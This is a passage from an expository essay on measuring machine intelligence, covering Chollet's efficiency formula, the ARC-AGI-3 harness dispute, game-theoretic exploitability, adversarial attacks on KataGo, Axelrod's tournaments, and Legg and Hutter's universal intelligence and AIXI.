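- E stands for experience, the relevant and new information that the system receives during training, relative to the size of the solution.
- G is the generalisation difficulty. It is the share of the solution still missing if one has the system in its starting state and the simplest program that handles all the training cases.

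Chollet measures all these shares by the length of computer programs. The size of a solution is the length of the shortest program that reaches skill θ. If a system's starting state lets us write that program in 800 bits instead of 1,000, then P is 0.2.

He illustrates generalisation with labelled points on a line. In training, the system learns that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". One of the simplest rules that fits these points is "true if above zero", but it fails if the test point is −0.1, labelled "true". A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one gets the answer right. G is high when the simplest rule for the training cases is a poor guide to the test.

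Suppose two systems are learning the same puzzle, whose solution takes 1,000 bits. For both, P is 0.2 and G is 0.4. Both are certain to learn it eventually, and we set ω and θ to 1. The quick learner needs 600 bits of relevant information, so it scores 0.4 / (0.2 + 0.6) = 0.5. The slow learner needs repetition and takes in 1,400 bits, so it scores 0.4 / (0.2 + 1.4) = 0.25. A system that starts with the solution already stored has a P of 1 and a G of 0, so it scores 0 however well it plays.

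Chollet's formula deals with both the checkers program and Block's machine, but for Block's machine it requires examining the internal state. A large enough table could include the right response to every possible lesson, so to an observer it would appear to learn new games as fast as anyone. The formula gives it a score of zero because its starting state already contains every solution, which makes G zero. Two systems that behave identically can therefore get different scores. Block argued that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on what produces it, and anyone who adopts Chollet's formula accepts a version of that thesis.

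The formula doesn't account for computing time, because it measures the length of a program and not how long the program takes to run. A short program could contain the rules of checkers, search every line of play to the end, and play perfectly if it had enough time. Schaeffer and colleagues estimated that such a search would take more than a lifetime, even on unreasonably optimistic assumptions. By Chollet's measure, a system that knows the rules already has nearly the whole solution, just as anyone who knows the definition of π already has its thousandth digit. The measure ignores the computing that went into the proof. Chollet says that he measures only the efficient use of information, and he lists computing, time, energy and risk as other kinds of efficiency that one could add.

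It is also doubtful that learning is all we mean by intelligence in the everyday sense. A speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's definition, raises this doubt while granting that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence. Tinsley probably had little left to learn about checkers in his later years, but it would be odd to say that he played without intelligence.

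Chollet does not claim that his definition is the only correct one. Someone has to choose the tasks and their values before the formula gives a number, and he chooses tasks that matter to people. He recommends comparing two systems only if they can learn the same tasks to the same level of skill and start with similar knowledge. The more intelligent system is then the one that needs less experience to reach that level.

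### Limited machines

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian start from computing resources, which Chollet leaves out. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), they call a program "bounded optimal" if no other program for the same machine obtains a higher expected utility in the same environment. They apply this standard to whole programs rather than individual actions. No machine we know of can always find the best chess move in ten seconds, but among the programs that a given machine can run, at least one must do as well as any other. Russell and Subramanian argue that bounded optimality is desirable and that people can construct programs that provably have it. They also suggest that artificial intelligence could usefully be defined as the study of bounded optimality, though they are less sure that this idea will last.

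Bounded optimality fits the conditional definition well because it makes the machine one of the conditions, but it does not support Block's verdict on stored answers. If a machine has plenty of storage and only has to play checkers, a table of perfect replies may be the best program it could run. If it has only a few kilobytes, the best program would have to search and estimate. Limited storage also explains why lookup tables are rare in ordinary life, where there are far too many possible situations to store a reply for each. Bounded optimality also can't be used to judge which of two different machines is more intelligent, since even a toaster's timer may well be the best program that the toaster's hardware can run.

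Block anticipates an appeal to limited resources. Some AI researchers would call a machine intelligent only if it avoids the exponential growth of search, in which each further step multiplies the work. Block replies that this already puts a condition on internal processing, so anyone who adopts it concedes his main point. He adds that a cleverly compressed table might meet the condition if the machine only has to postpone the growth for long enough, while human beings might fail it if the growth has to be avoided altogether. The lenient version is not much of a problem for someone who states the limits separately for each game. She can accept that a table that fits within a game's limits is effective in that game, and add that in most games no table fits.

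Wang defines intelligence as adapting with insufficient knowledge and resources. An intelligent system in this sense has limited memory and processing power, must respond in time, and may face tasks for which nobody has prepared it. The checkers database does not meet this definition because its answers were complete before the game began. Similarly, we do not ordinarily credit a student with intelligence for reciting a proof she has memorised.

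But Wang's definition also has awkward consequences. A problem could stop requiring intelligence merely because the system solving it was given more memory. An agent with unlimited computing power might get the highest score under Legg and Hutter's definition, yet it would not count as intelligent under Wang's. When two systems both adapt to scarce resources, the definition alone provides no way to score them.

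### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

Chollet put his principles into a series of tests called ARC. The tasks assume only the basic knowledge that people seem to be born with, such as ideas of objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry. The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to act to find out what each move does and what counts as winning. Players who need fewer actions score higher, because the number of actions indicates how much experience they needed.

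In September 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two very different scores for the same model. ARC Prize, which Chollet co-founded, ran Astra on two harnesses and published the results. A harness is the software that shows the model the game, passes the model's moves back, and controls what the model keeps from one turn to the next.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
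|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, come from different effort settings. When the settings match, the gap is 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort.

With the Standard harness, the model receives everything it needs to solve each game, but it has to choose what to record in notes for later turns. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own methods to manage the model's context, the material it can use when choosing a move. This harness preserves the model's private reasoning between requests, in a form the testers cannot read, and condenses the conversation when it grows long.

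Two months earlier, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI had complained that the harness ARC Prize was then using discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its earlier moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old material raised its score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI has an obvious interest in attributing the low score to the harness, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support that explanation.

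They do not show how much each of the two changes contributed. When ARC Prize set the reasoning effort to "none", there should have been little private reasoning to preserve, but the adapter still raised the score by more than 60 points. Compaction, or something else in the adapter, presumably caused much of that gain.

Many reports compare Astra's score of 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the standard harness, and admits that TNW had made the same comparison. Both the model and the harness differ between the two scores, so comparing them can't show how much better the new model is.

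ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for comparing models from different companies because every model then plays through the same interface. But this does not give every model the same resources, because a model trained to rely on its earlier reasoning loses more when the harness discards that reasoning. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that when OpenAI published its July results, Chollet said testers may use general settings available to all of a company's customers, but not a harness built for the benchmark. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" between companies and found it acceptable as long as testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

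The adapter seems fairer for a comparison with people, because the human testers could remember what they had been thinking a moment before. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median tester on 96 per cent of the levels. In Chollet's terms, this result concerns E, the experience gained during the game. It does not settle P, the prior knowledge, because ARC Prize did not measure how much of what Astra had learned in training was useful in these games. The number of actions also excludes the computing Astra used to choose each action.

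ARC Prize also ran Astra on another harness that let it write and run its own programs, and Astra built maze solvers and planners for particular games. ARC Prize credits those results to the model and its tools together, because the human testers had no such tools. Whether the adapter is also a tool depends on whether we count a model's record of its own reasoning as part of the model.

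## Opponents: why the better player depends on who else is playing

Even when two players have the same goal, rules, information and resources, which of them is better may depend on whom they play. Rock-paper-scissors is a simple example. Rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, and paper beats rock. Let a win be worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0.

Suppose Rita plays rock 60 per cent of the time and paper and scissors 20 per cent each, while Sam plays scissors 60 per cent of the time and rock and paper 20 per cent each. A player who always plays paper wins 60 per cent of her rounds against Rita and loses 20 per cent, so she averages 0.4 points a round. Against Sam she wins 20 per cent and loses 60 per cent, so she averages −0.4. A player who chooses each move with equal probability wins, loses and ties equally often against any opponent.

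| Policy | Against Rita | Against Sam | Against the worst opponent for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always paper | 0.4 | −0.4 | −1 |
| Always rock | 0 | 0.4 | −1 |
| Uniform random | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Which policy is better depends on the opponent. Always showing paper is the best of these policies against Rita and the worst against Sam.

### Best response, equilibrium and exploitability

A best response to an opponent's policy is a policy that earns at least as much against it as any other. Paper is the best response to Rita, and rock is the best response to Sam. An equilibrium is a combination of policies, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the others, so no player can gain by changing her policy alone. The only equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors is for both players to choose each move with probability one third.

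Rock-paper-scissors is a zero-sum game, which means that whatever one player gains the other loses. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of options has a definite value, provided the players may randomise. If U(p, q) is the first player's expected utility when she uses policy p and her opponent uses q, then

v = max over p of [min over q of U(p, q)] = min over q of [max over p of U(p, q)]

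The first expression is the highest result she can guarantee. She works out the worst that any opponent could do to each of her policies, then picks the policy whose worst case is best. The second is the lowest result an opponent can hold her to by choosing a policy well. Von Neumann showed that the two are equal. Game theorists call this number the minimax value, and in rock-paper-scissors it is 0.

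The exploitability of a policy is how far it falls short of that value against the opponent best suited to beat it:

exploitability(p) = v − min over q of U(p, q)

Random play has an exploitability of 0. Rita's is 0.4, because a player who always shows paper wins that much from her per round on average. Always showing paper has an exploitability of 1, the highest possible, because scissors beats it every time.

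A good player might aim to be hard to beat or to profit from other people's mistakes. Random play in rock-paper-scissors is impossible to beat on average, but it earns nothing even against someone who shows rock every time. A player can compromise by showing paper half the time and rock and scissors a quarter of the time each. She then earns 0.1 a round from Rita, but she would lose 0.25 a round to an opponent who always shows scissors. Leaning twice as far towards paper doubles both the gain and the possible loss. Whether she should take the risk depends on whether Rita is likely to notice and change her habits.

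The conflict is milder in games where some moves are bad against any competent opponent. In poker, for example, a player who keeps folding strong hands loses money to an equilibrium policy, even though that policy does not adapt to her habits.

### Libratus and near-equilibrium poker

*Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* describes Libratus, a program Brown and Sandholm built to play two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. The game has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, so nobody can calculate an equilibrium exactly, and Libratus uses three methods to approximate one.

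- Before the match, it plays a simplified version of the game against itself, treating similar hands and similar bets as identical. It gradually favours the actions that would have done better in earlier games, which gives it a "blueprint" for the whole game.
- During a hand, it works out a more detailed policy for the betting that remains. It looks for a policy that leaves the opponent no better off than the blueprint would, whatever cards she holds.
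- Overnight, it calculates responses to bet sizes that its opponents often used and the blueprint lacked.

In January 2017 Libratus played 120,000 hands against four leading professionals over 20 days. It won by an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand (the big blind is a compulsory bet that sets the stakes). Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* gives the final lead as $1,766,250 in chips, or almost $15 a hand. If the hands are independent, luck would be very unlikely to produce a margin this large (p = 0.0002).

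Libratus won almost entirely without looking for its opponents' mistakes. Designers of game-playing programs had often tried to detect errors, such as folding too often, and exploit them. Brown and Sandholm mostly avoided this because "trying to exploit the opponent opens up oneself to being exploited". Overnight, Libratus used the professionals' bets to choose what to analyze, but the resulting repairs were mainly meant to work against any opponent.

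The match alone doesn't prove that Libratus is hard to beat. It was a serious test, because the professionals had 20 days to search for a weakness and a share of $200,000 in prize money as an incentive. But the opponent best suited to beat Libratus might play nothing like them. Brown and Sandholm calculated exploitability exactly only in smaller versions of poker. In these versions, they compared recalculating the policy mid-hand with and without the condition that protects against any cards the opponent might hold. Without the condition, exploitability fell from 91 to 6 thousandths of a big blind in one version but rose from 41 to 397 in another. With it, exploitability fell by more than a factor of four in all three versions they tried. Earlier designers had preferred to leave the condition out because their programs did better without it in matches against other programs.

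### Why one rating is not enough

Chess players usually compare themselves by Elo rating, a single number that goes up when they win and down when they lose. The predicted score of player A against player B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

A lead of 200 points predicts a score of 76 per cent, and a lead of 400 predicts 91 per cent.

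Ratings rank all the players in a single order, so if A ranks above B and B above C, A must rank above C. A game is transitive if its results follow this pattern and cyclic if they form a loop, as in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose A beats B in 70 per cent of their games, B beats C in 70 per cent, and C beats A in 70 per cent. If they all meet equally often, they end up with equal ratings, so Elo predicts that each player will win 50 per cent of the games in every pairing, when one of the two actually wins 70 per cent.

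Balduzzi and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, give the exact condition under which Elo works. They take the logarithm of the odds that one player beats another, which under Elo is proportional to the difference between their ratings. Adding these differences around any loop must give zero:

(r_A − r_B) + (r_B − r_C) + (r_C − r_A) = 0

In our example, each logarithm is ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85. The sum is 2.54, so no set of ratings can reproduce the results. Balduzzi and colleagues propose a multidimensional Elo that gives each player extra numbers besides the rating. With two extra numbers, we can picture each player as a point on a map, and each point's direction from the centre affects who has the advantage. Three points spaced evenly around a circle reproduce the loop.

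*On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) emphasises that Elo can also fail when there is no loop. If A beats B 60 per cent of the time and B beats C 60 per cent of the time, Elo predicts that A beats C 69 per cent of the time. If A actually beats C 95 per cent of the time, the order of the players is still clear, but no Elo ratings fit all three percentages.

Most real games have both transitive and cyclic parts. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) calls such games hybrid. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) picture a game as a spinning top whose height represents strength and whose width represents the number of cycles among policies of that strength. The top is widest in the middle, so cycles are most common among middling players and become rarer towards perfect play. They proved that a wide class of games has this shape and found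 it in the nine games they tested. The top probably narrows as play improves because a nearly perfect player has few weaknesses for a specialist to attack.

To find the width, they start from a table of results between many policies and calculate an equilibrium for a contest in which each side picks one policy. The policies that appear in the equilibrium form the strongest layer. Removing this layer and repeating the calculation on the remaining policies gives the next one. A layer with many policies is wide because no single policy in it dominates the others.

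*JiangJun* (2023) reports the same shape in more than 10,000 games of Xiangqi (Chinese chess), and *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) finds it in chess. The chess analysis treats everyone within a narrow band of ratings as one player, which could hide cycles between individuals. Collections of ordinary games also include few opponents who trained only to beat one particular player.

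### KataGo and the opponents that beat it

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents of this kind in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. Their target was KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, which had learned by playing against itself. A new program, the adversary, played many games against fixed copies of KataGo and learned only from its own side of each game. It started against early, weak versions and moved on to stronger ones as it improved. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's neural network to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's internal values.

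Their first adversary was trained with 0.13 per cent as much computing as KataGo, and won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to end the game too early. After blocking this trick, the researchers trained a second adversary that led KataGo to misjudge the safety of large groups of stones. It won more than 97 per cent of its games even when KataGo searched deeply enough to play far better than any human. Human experts could learn the method and use it to beat KataGo unaided.

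Both adversaries beat KataGo but lose to amateurs, whom KataGo beats. Wang and colleagues were looking for a cycle like this, because an adversary that also beat everybody else would just be a better Go program. Elo ratings would describe this cycle poorly. An adversary that played only KataGo would be rated about 600 points above it, while one that played only amateurs would be rated below them.

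Wang and colleagues point out that an adversary's success gives a lower bound on its victim's exploitability. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and the players take each colour equally often, the minimax value is 0.5. The victim, a program that beats the best human players, lost 97 per cent of its games to one adversary, so its exploitability is at least 0.47, close to the maximum of 0.5.

The result seems to count against the spinning-top picture, because the cycle includes KataGo, one of the strongest Go players. The picture could still be right if the top starts to narrow well above KataGo, which is far from perfect play. But then it gives less reason to conclude, as many readers would, that cycles stop mattering once players are much better than humans.

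In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences and trained new adversaries against each. The first, which KataGo's developers had already tried, was to add positions from the known attack to KataGo's training. The second was a nine-round arms race in which they trained KataGo to resist the latest adversary, then trained the adversary to beat the improved KataGo. The table also includes results from Wang and colleagues and from *Beyond the Board*, an account by the research organisation FAR.AI. "Visits" measure how much KataGo searches before each move, and Tseng's team puts the threshold for superhuman play at 64 visits.

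| Version of KataGo | Visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022, no defence | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| December 2023, trained on known attacks | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, trained on known attacks | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024, trained on more attacks | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of the arms race | 65,536 | 42% |

The adversaries in the table differ because the researchers retrained them against the later versions. The defended versions resisted the attacks they had trained on, and the new adversaries usually won less often than the original had. Attackers still had the advantage, though. After the arms race, the final KataGo lost only a few per cent of its games to the adversaries from earlier rounds, but a new adversary trained with less than 5 per cent as much computing as KataGo beat it in 81 per cent of games at 512 visits.

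The third defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network with another, the vision transformer. The resulting program played Go at a professional level but had the same general weakness, so the type of network can't be the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is training by self-play. A program that only plays against copies of itself may never face an opponent that punishes its mistake. Human novices can learn to defend against these attacks from a short explanation.

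### Scoring players by their mistakes

Since results depend on the opponents, one might judge players by the quality of their moves instead. The game theorist Mehmet Mars Seven combines both in what he calls a Game Intelligence score. It starts with the points a player got from a game under tournament scoring and subtracts what her mistakes cost her according to a reference machine. In chess, the machine is a strong program such as Stockfish, which evaluates the best available move and the move she played:

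raw score = points from the game − Σ (value of the best move − value of the move played)

A player who wins after two mistakes that lose 0.3 and 0.2 points has the same raw score, 0.5, as a player who draws without making any mistakes.

Seven then adjusts for the opponent's Elo rating, because avoiding mistakes is easier against a weak player. Scores against an opponent rated 2800 stay the same, but a raw score of 0.5 against one rated 2400 drops to about 0.09. Finally, he rescales the scores so that regular players on the website Lichess average 100 with a standard deviation of 15, as in IQ tests.

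Seven applied the score to more than a billion chess moves. Magnus Carlsen scored highest in the world championship games. In a larger set of elite games, Carlsen, Garry Kasparov and Bobby Fischer scored significantly higher than other grandmasters, but the differences among the three could easily be due to chance. For games between chess programs, Seven used each program's opponent as the reference machine, and Stockfish came first.

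Seven acknowledges that the move Stockfish rates highest is not always the best one against a human. He derived the values of moves from games that Stockfish played against itself, so a move's value is roughly the result to expect if Stockfish played both sides from there. Consider again the player who can force a draw or enter a sharp line that wins six times in ten, and suppose the line is a trap that works so often only because her opponent is short of time. Stockfish rates the trap at 0.3, because a perfect opponent would usually see through it. The trap still gives her the better expected result, 0.6 rather than 0.5, but it counts as a mistake of 0.2, so her expected raw score falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

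A trap that worked nine times in ten would raise her score as well as her result, since Seven includes the outcome of the game. But she was trying to beat a man with two minutes on his clock, and the mistake term always compares her with a player who faces the machine. Her score therefore still depends on an opponent, which is now partly the reference machine. That machine can also be wrong. If KataGo were the reference for Go, it would presumably count many of the adversary's moves as mistakes, even though those moves beat KataGo.

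### Axelrod's tournaments

In a zero-sum game, doing well means beating the opponent, but in most of life the two are different. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. A player always scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet two defectors each score less than two cooperators.

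Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod held two tournaments for computer programs that played this game repeatedly. In the first, 14 programs and one that chose at random each played 200 rounds against every program, including a copy of itself. The highest total score went to Tit for Tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move.

Tit for Tat can't outscore any opponent in a match. The scores differ only because of rounds in which one side defects alone, and each such round gains the defector 5 points on the other side. Tit for Tat defects only in reply to an earlier defection, so it never defects more often than its opponent. It therefore either ties the match or loses by 5 points. In one match it lost 225 to 230, whereas two programs that always cooperated would have scored 600 each.

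Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, re-ranked the programs by matches won. Tit for Tat dropped from first to last, with no wins. The program with the most wins, twelve, had finished in the bottom five on points. The winners had often beaten their opponents by only a few points in matches where both did badly.

Being hard to beat is also less useful in this game. A program that always defects guarantees itself 200 points over 200 rounds, and no policy can guarantee more. Tit for Tat guarantees only 199, because an opponent can defect in every round. But two copies of Tit for Tat get 600 points each when they play each other, while two programs that always defect get only 200 each.

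No policy is a best response to every opponent in this game. Against a program that always cooperates, the best response is to defect every time, which earns 1,000 points. Against a program that cooperates until its opponent defects and then defects forever, defecting on the first move earns at most 204 points, while always cooperating earns 600. A player who doesn't know which of these programs she is facing has to make her first move before she can find out.

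Tit for Tat's first place also depended on the format and on who else took part. Rapoport and colleagues used the original scores to simulate every way of splitting the 15 programs into three groups of five, with the group winners meeting in a final. Tit for Tat won 11 per cent of these tournaments, and another program won 30 per cent. The top eight programs in Axelrod's tournament were all "nice", meaning they never defected first. Their order depended largely on how they did against two programs that were not nice. When Rapoport and colleagues let the eight play only one another, Tit for Tat tied for last.

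Axelrod's second tournament had 63 programs, which were not given the length of each match in advance. Tit for Tat won again. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod’s second tournament*, restored the programs' original code and ran the tournament 25,000 times, because some of the programs make random choices. Tit for Tat won about 63 per cent of the reruns. A program by Otto Borufsen, which resembles Tit for Tat but is designed to end long exchanges of retaliation, won most of the others. Axelrod ran the tournament only once, so different random numbers might well have produced a different winner.

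Knight and colleagues then added many programs from later research. Tit for Tat was hard to displace while the original entries made up most of the field. But several little-known programs from 1980 did well in more varied fields and when moves sometimes went wrong by accident.

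## From one game to many: can the conditions be averaged away?

If the better player depends on the game and on who else is playing, an obvious remedy is to test each player in a great many games and take the average. Schools do this when they combine marks in different subjects. Legg and Hutter do it for every game that a computer could run, including games against computable opponents. They define the universal intelligence of a policy π as

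Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- μ is one environment, which covers the rules, the chances and any opponents.
- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a program can compute and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the policy can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program has to be written for some fixed computer, called the reference machine.

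A string of a trillion zeros has low Kolmogorov complexity, because a short program can print zeros in a loop. A long irregular string usually has no description much shorter than itself. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so an environment with a complexity of 10 bits counts 1,024 times as much as one with a complexity of 20. The weights add up to no more than 1, so the infinite sum is finite.

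Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Most people continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58. The weights also provide a reason to say "Yes" in the game with the twenty $10 notes. "Yes always pays" takes a shorter program than "Yes pays until the thirteenth round, when the questioner shoots", so it gets more weight, and a player who says "Yes" does better on average.

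A complex environment can be easy. If it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, doing nothing is a perfect policy. Legg and Hutter weight environments by complexity rather than difficulty because Occam's razor applies to hypotheses about the world.

The formula has no separate symbol for the goal, which enters through the reward. Ordinary Nim and misère Nim are therefore two environments with the same moves but different rewards, and the sum includes both. Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, object that a goal covering all goals would be absurd, because any actions that served some of them would harm others. The objection holds for an agent that ignores its rewards. Suppose we pair an environment with a twin that behaves identically but reverses the rewards, so that a history worth 0.9 in one is worth 0.1 in the other. An agent that ignores rewards acts the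 same way in both and averages exactly one half. An agent that learns from its rewards can work out which twin it is in and do better, unless the first informative reward comes after its last useful move.

Patience is another condition the formula has to account for. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 a round, while another explores for 80 rounds at 0.2 and then earns 1.0. After 100 rounds the quick agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 it trails by 900 to 936. Legg and Hutter did not want a setting for patience in their definition, so they capped each environment's total reward at 1, which makes the relative value of early and late rewards part of the environment.

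The measure ranks simple agents sensibly. A program that records which action has brought the best rewards after each observation scores higher than Deep Blue, because it can exploit some pattern in most environments and Deep Blue can only play chess. Looking ahead raises the score further. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, an agent at the bottom of a playground slide can rest for a small reward or climb for none. Sliding down in the next round brings more than five times the reward of resting for two rounds, but an agent that considers only the next reward climbs only by accident.

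### Solomonoff's predictor and AIXI

AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter introduced in 2000, achieves the highest possible score. It combines a prediction method with a search over actions.

The method of prediction is Solomonoff induction, which starts with every computable hypothesis about what is producing the data and gives each one a weight of 2^(−K). After each observation, it multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability the hypothesis assigned to that observation. Its forecast is the weighted average of all the hypotheses' forecasts.

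Suppose the data so far are 01010101 and only two hypotheses fit. "Alternate forever" takes 10 bits, and "alternate for eight digits, then print only ones" takes 18. The shorter hypothesis has 2⁸, or 256, times the weight of the longer one, so the forecast probability that the next digit is 0 is about 99.6 per cent. If the next digit is 1, the shorter hypothesis's weight drops to zero and the longer one then has all the weight.

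AIXI applies the same weights to environments that respond to its actions. On each turn it updates the weights, calculates the expected total reward of every possible plan, and takes the first action of the best one. Each plan specifies how to respond to every possible observation. AIXI maximises Legg and Hutter's measure because its initial probabilities for which environment it is in are the same as the weights in the measure.

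No program can compute AIXI. To find K(μ), we would need the shortest program that produces μ, but some shorter candidates may run forever, and Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can identify all of these. Even if we knew K, the search would be too large to carry out, because with ten actions and ten possible observations per round, 20 rounds can unfold in 10⁴⁰ ways.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that a computable policy can still come as close as we like to AIXI's score on a version of the measure in which distant rewards count for less and less. The policy can store AIXI's actions for enough early rounds in a lookup table and do anything afterwards. Nobody has a way to compile the table, but a policy that used it would resemble Block's conversation machine and have nearly the highest possible intelligence by this measure.

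### Testing agents on sampled games

Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, proposed a version that people could actually use. They replace K with something computable:

complexity = length of the game's description + log (time needed to run the game)

With logarithms to base 2, doubling the running time halves the weight. The tester draws games at random, with simpler games more likely to come up, and averages the agent's results instead of summing over infinitely many environments. The estimate improves as the test runs longer. Many of the games will be trivial or impossible, but these hardly affect the ranking because almost every agent gets the same result on them.

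Schaul and colleagues also give the agent a time budget. They reject dividing its performance by the time it uses, a measure similar to Muehlhauser's division of success by resources, because an agent could then score highly by moving very fast and at random. An agent that takes ten seconds to earn 0.9 would get 0.09 a second, whereas one that earns 0.1 by moving randomly for a thousandth of a second would get 100. In their test, the agent can practise without being scored and decides when the scored phase begins. If the tester instead rewarded improvement, an agent could gain by playing badly at first.

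The games have to be written in some language, and the choice of language affects the weights. Tic-tac-toe takes two pages in the language of Stanford's General Game Playing Competition but only six lines in Ludi, a language specialised for board games. A tester who used Ludi would therefore give tic-tac-toe more weight relative to games that Ludi describes less compactly. Entrants in the Stanford competition receive the complete rules of games they have not seen before, which, as Schaul and colleagues point out, favours reasoning over learning. ARC-AGI-3 gives players no instructions and has the opposite bias.

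### How the weights decide the ranking

Suppose agents A and B play three games, and two examiners average the same scores with different weights.

| Agent | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 | Weights 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | Weights 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.53 | 0.58 |

A has the higher average whenever Game 1 carries more than four ninths of the total weight, and otherwise B does at least as well. If one agent did better in all three games, the weights would not affect the order. When neither does, the average can't rank them until somebody chooses the weights, so the weights become another condition.

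K measures an environment's complexity, but its value also depends on the reference machine, much as the length of a text depends on the language. Legg and Hutter's weights therefore depend on the machine too, even if they did not choose the weights to suit anyone. For any two universal machines (machines that can run any program, given a suitable translation), a translator program lets one run the other's programs, so changing the machine raises any K by at most the length of the translator. This constant is negligible when we measure the complexity of a long string, but the weights are powers of two, so a shift of 20 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

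Solomonoff induction can cope with this because, when it predicts a sequence that some program generates, the number of mistakes is at most a fixed multiple of the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity. A different machine therefore adds only a limited number of mistakes. A predictor keeps receiving data whatever it forecasts, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, and its initial weights may keep it from ever trying the action that would correct them.

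Leike and Hutter use this difference to make AIXI follow almost any policy, such as "do nothing". They construct an environment that behaves exactly like AIXI's usual mixture of environments until the agent does something, then sends it to "hell", where it gets zero reward forever. Suppose the new weights give this environment ten times the weight of the usual mixture. If the agent acts, it gets nothing in hell and at most 1 otherwise, so it can expect at most 1/11, or about 0.09. If it expects 0.2 from doing nothing, it does nothing. The relative weights then never change, because the environment and the usual mixture make the same predictions until the agent acts.

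From this construction and a similar one, they derive three results:

- An AIXI built with one reference machine can score almost as low as possible on a measure that uses another.
- Whatever AIXI's first action is, some choice of weights gives AIXI a score close to 0 and some other agents a score close to 1. The examiner only has to put nearly all the weight on an environment that punishes that action.
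- Any computable policy, including "do nothing", can score almost as high as possible on a suitable measure.

These machines are unnatural, as Leike and Hutter say. Legg and Hutter had expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference to highly intelligent agents. They may be right, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. Requiring the translators between machines to be short doesn't help much. A machine that gives hell 1,000 times the weight of the usual mixture can run the old machine's programs with only about 10 extra bits. The translator in the other direction has to describe the policy that AIXI will follow, but that description is short if the policy is "do nothing". Besides, a translator is short only relative to a machine we have already chosen.

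Forcing the agent to explore would make it depend less on its initial weights, and other researchers have designed agents that do this. But exploration can be disastrous in a world where some mistakes are permanent. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory of intelligence", which is a concession from Hutter, who invented AIXI and helped to devise the measure.

### No free lunch

Leike and Hutter prove that no agent does at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in at least one, so this comparison cannot rank agents without weights. If two policies ever choose differently, some environment leads both to the point where they diverge, then gives one choice the maximum reward forever and the other nothing. Another environment reverses these rewards.

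Giving every possibility the same weight doesn't help either. Suppose a player sees two cards, each red or black, and has to guess the colour of a third. There are eight possible arrangements. The rule "guess the colour of the second card" is right in four of them, and so is every other rule, including "guess the opposite colour". David Wolpert and William Macready proved theorems of this kind in 1997, known as the no-free-lunch theorems. They showed that every search method that never tries the same option twice does equally well when averaged equally over all possible problems of a certain kind.

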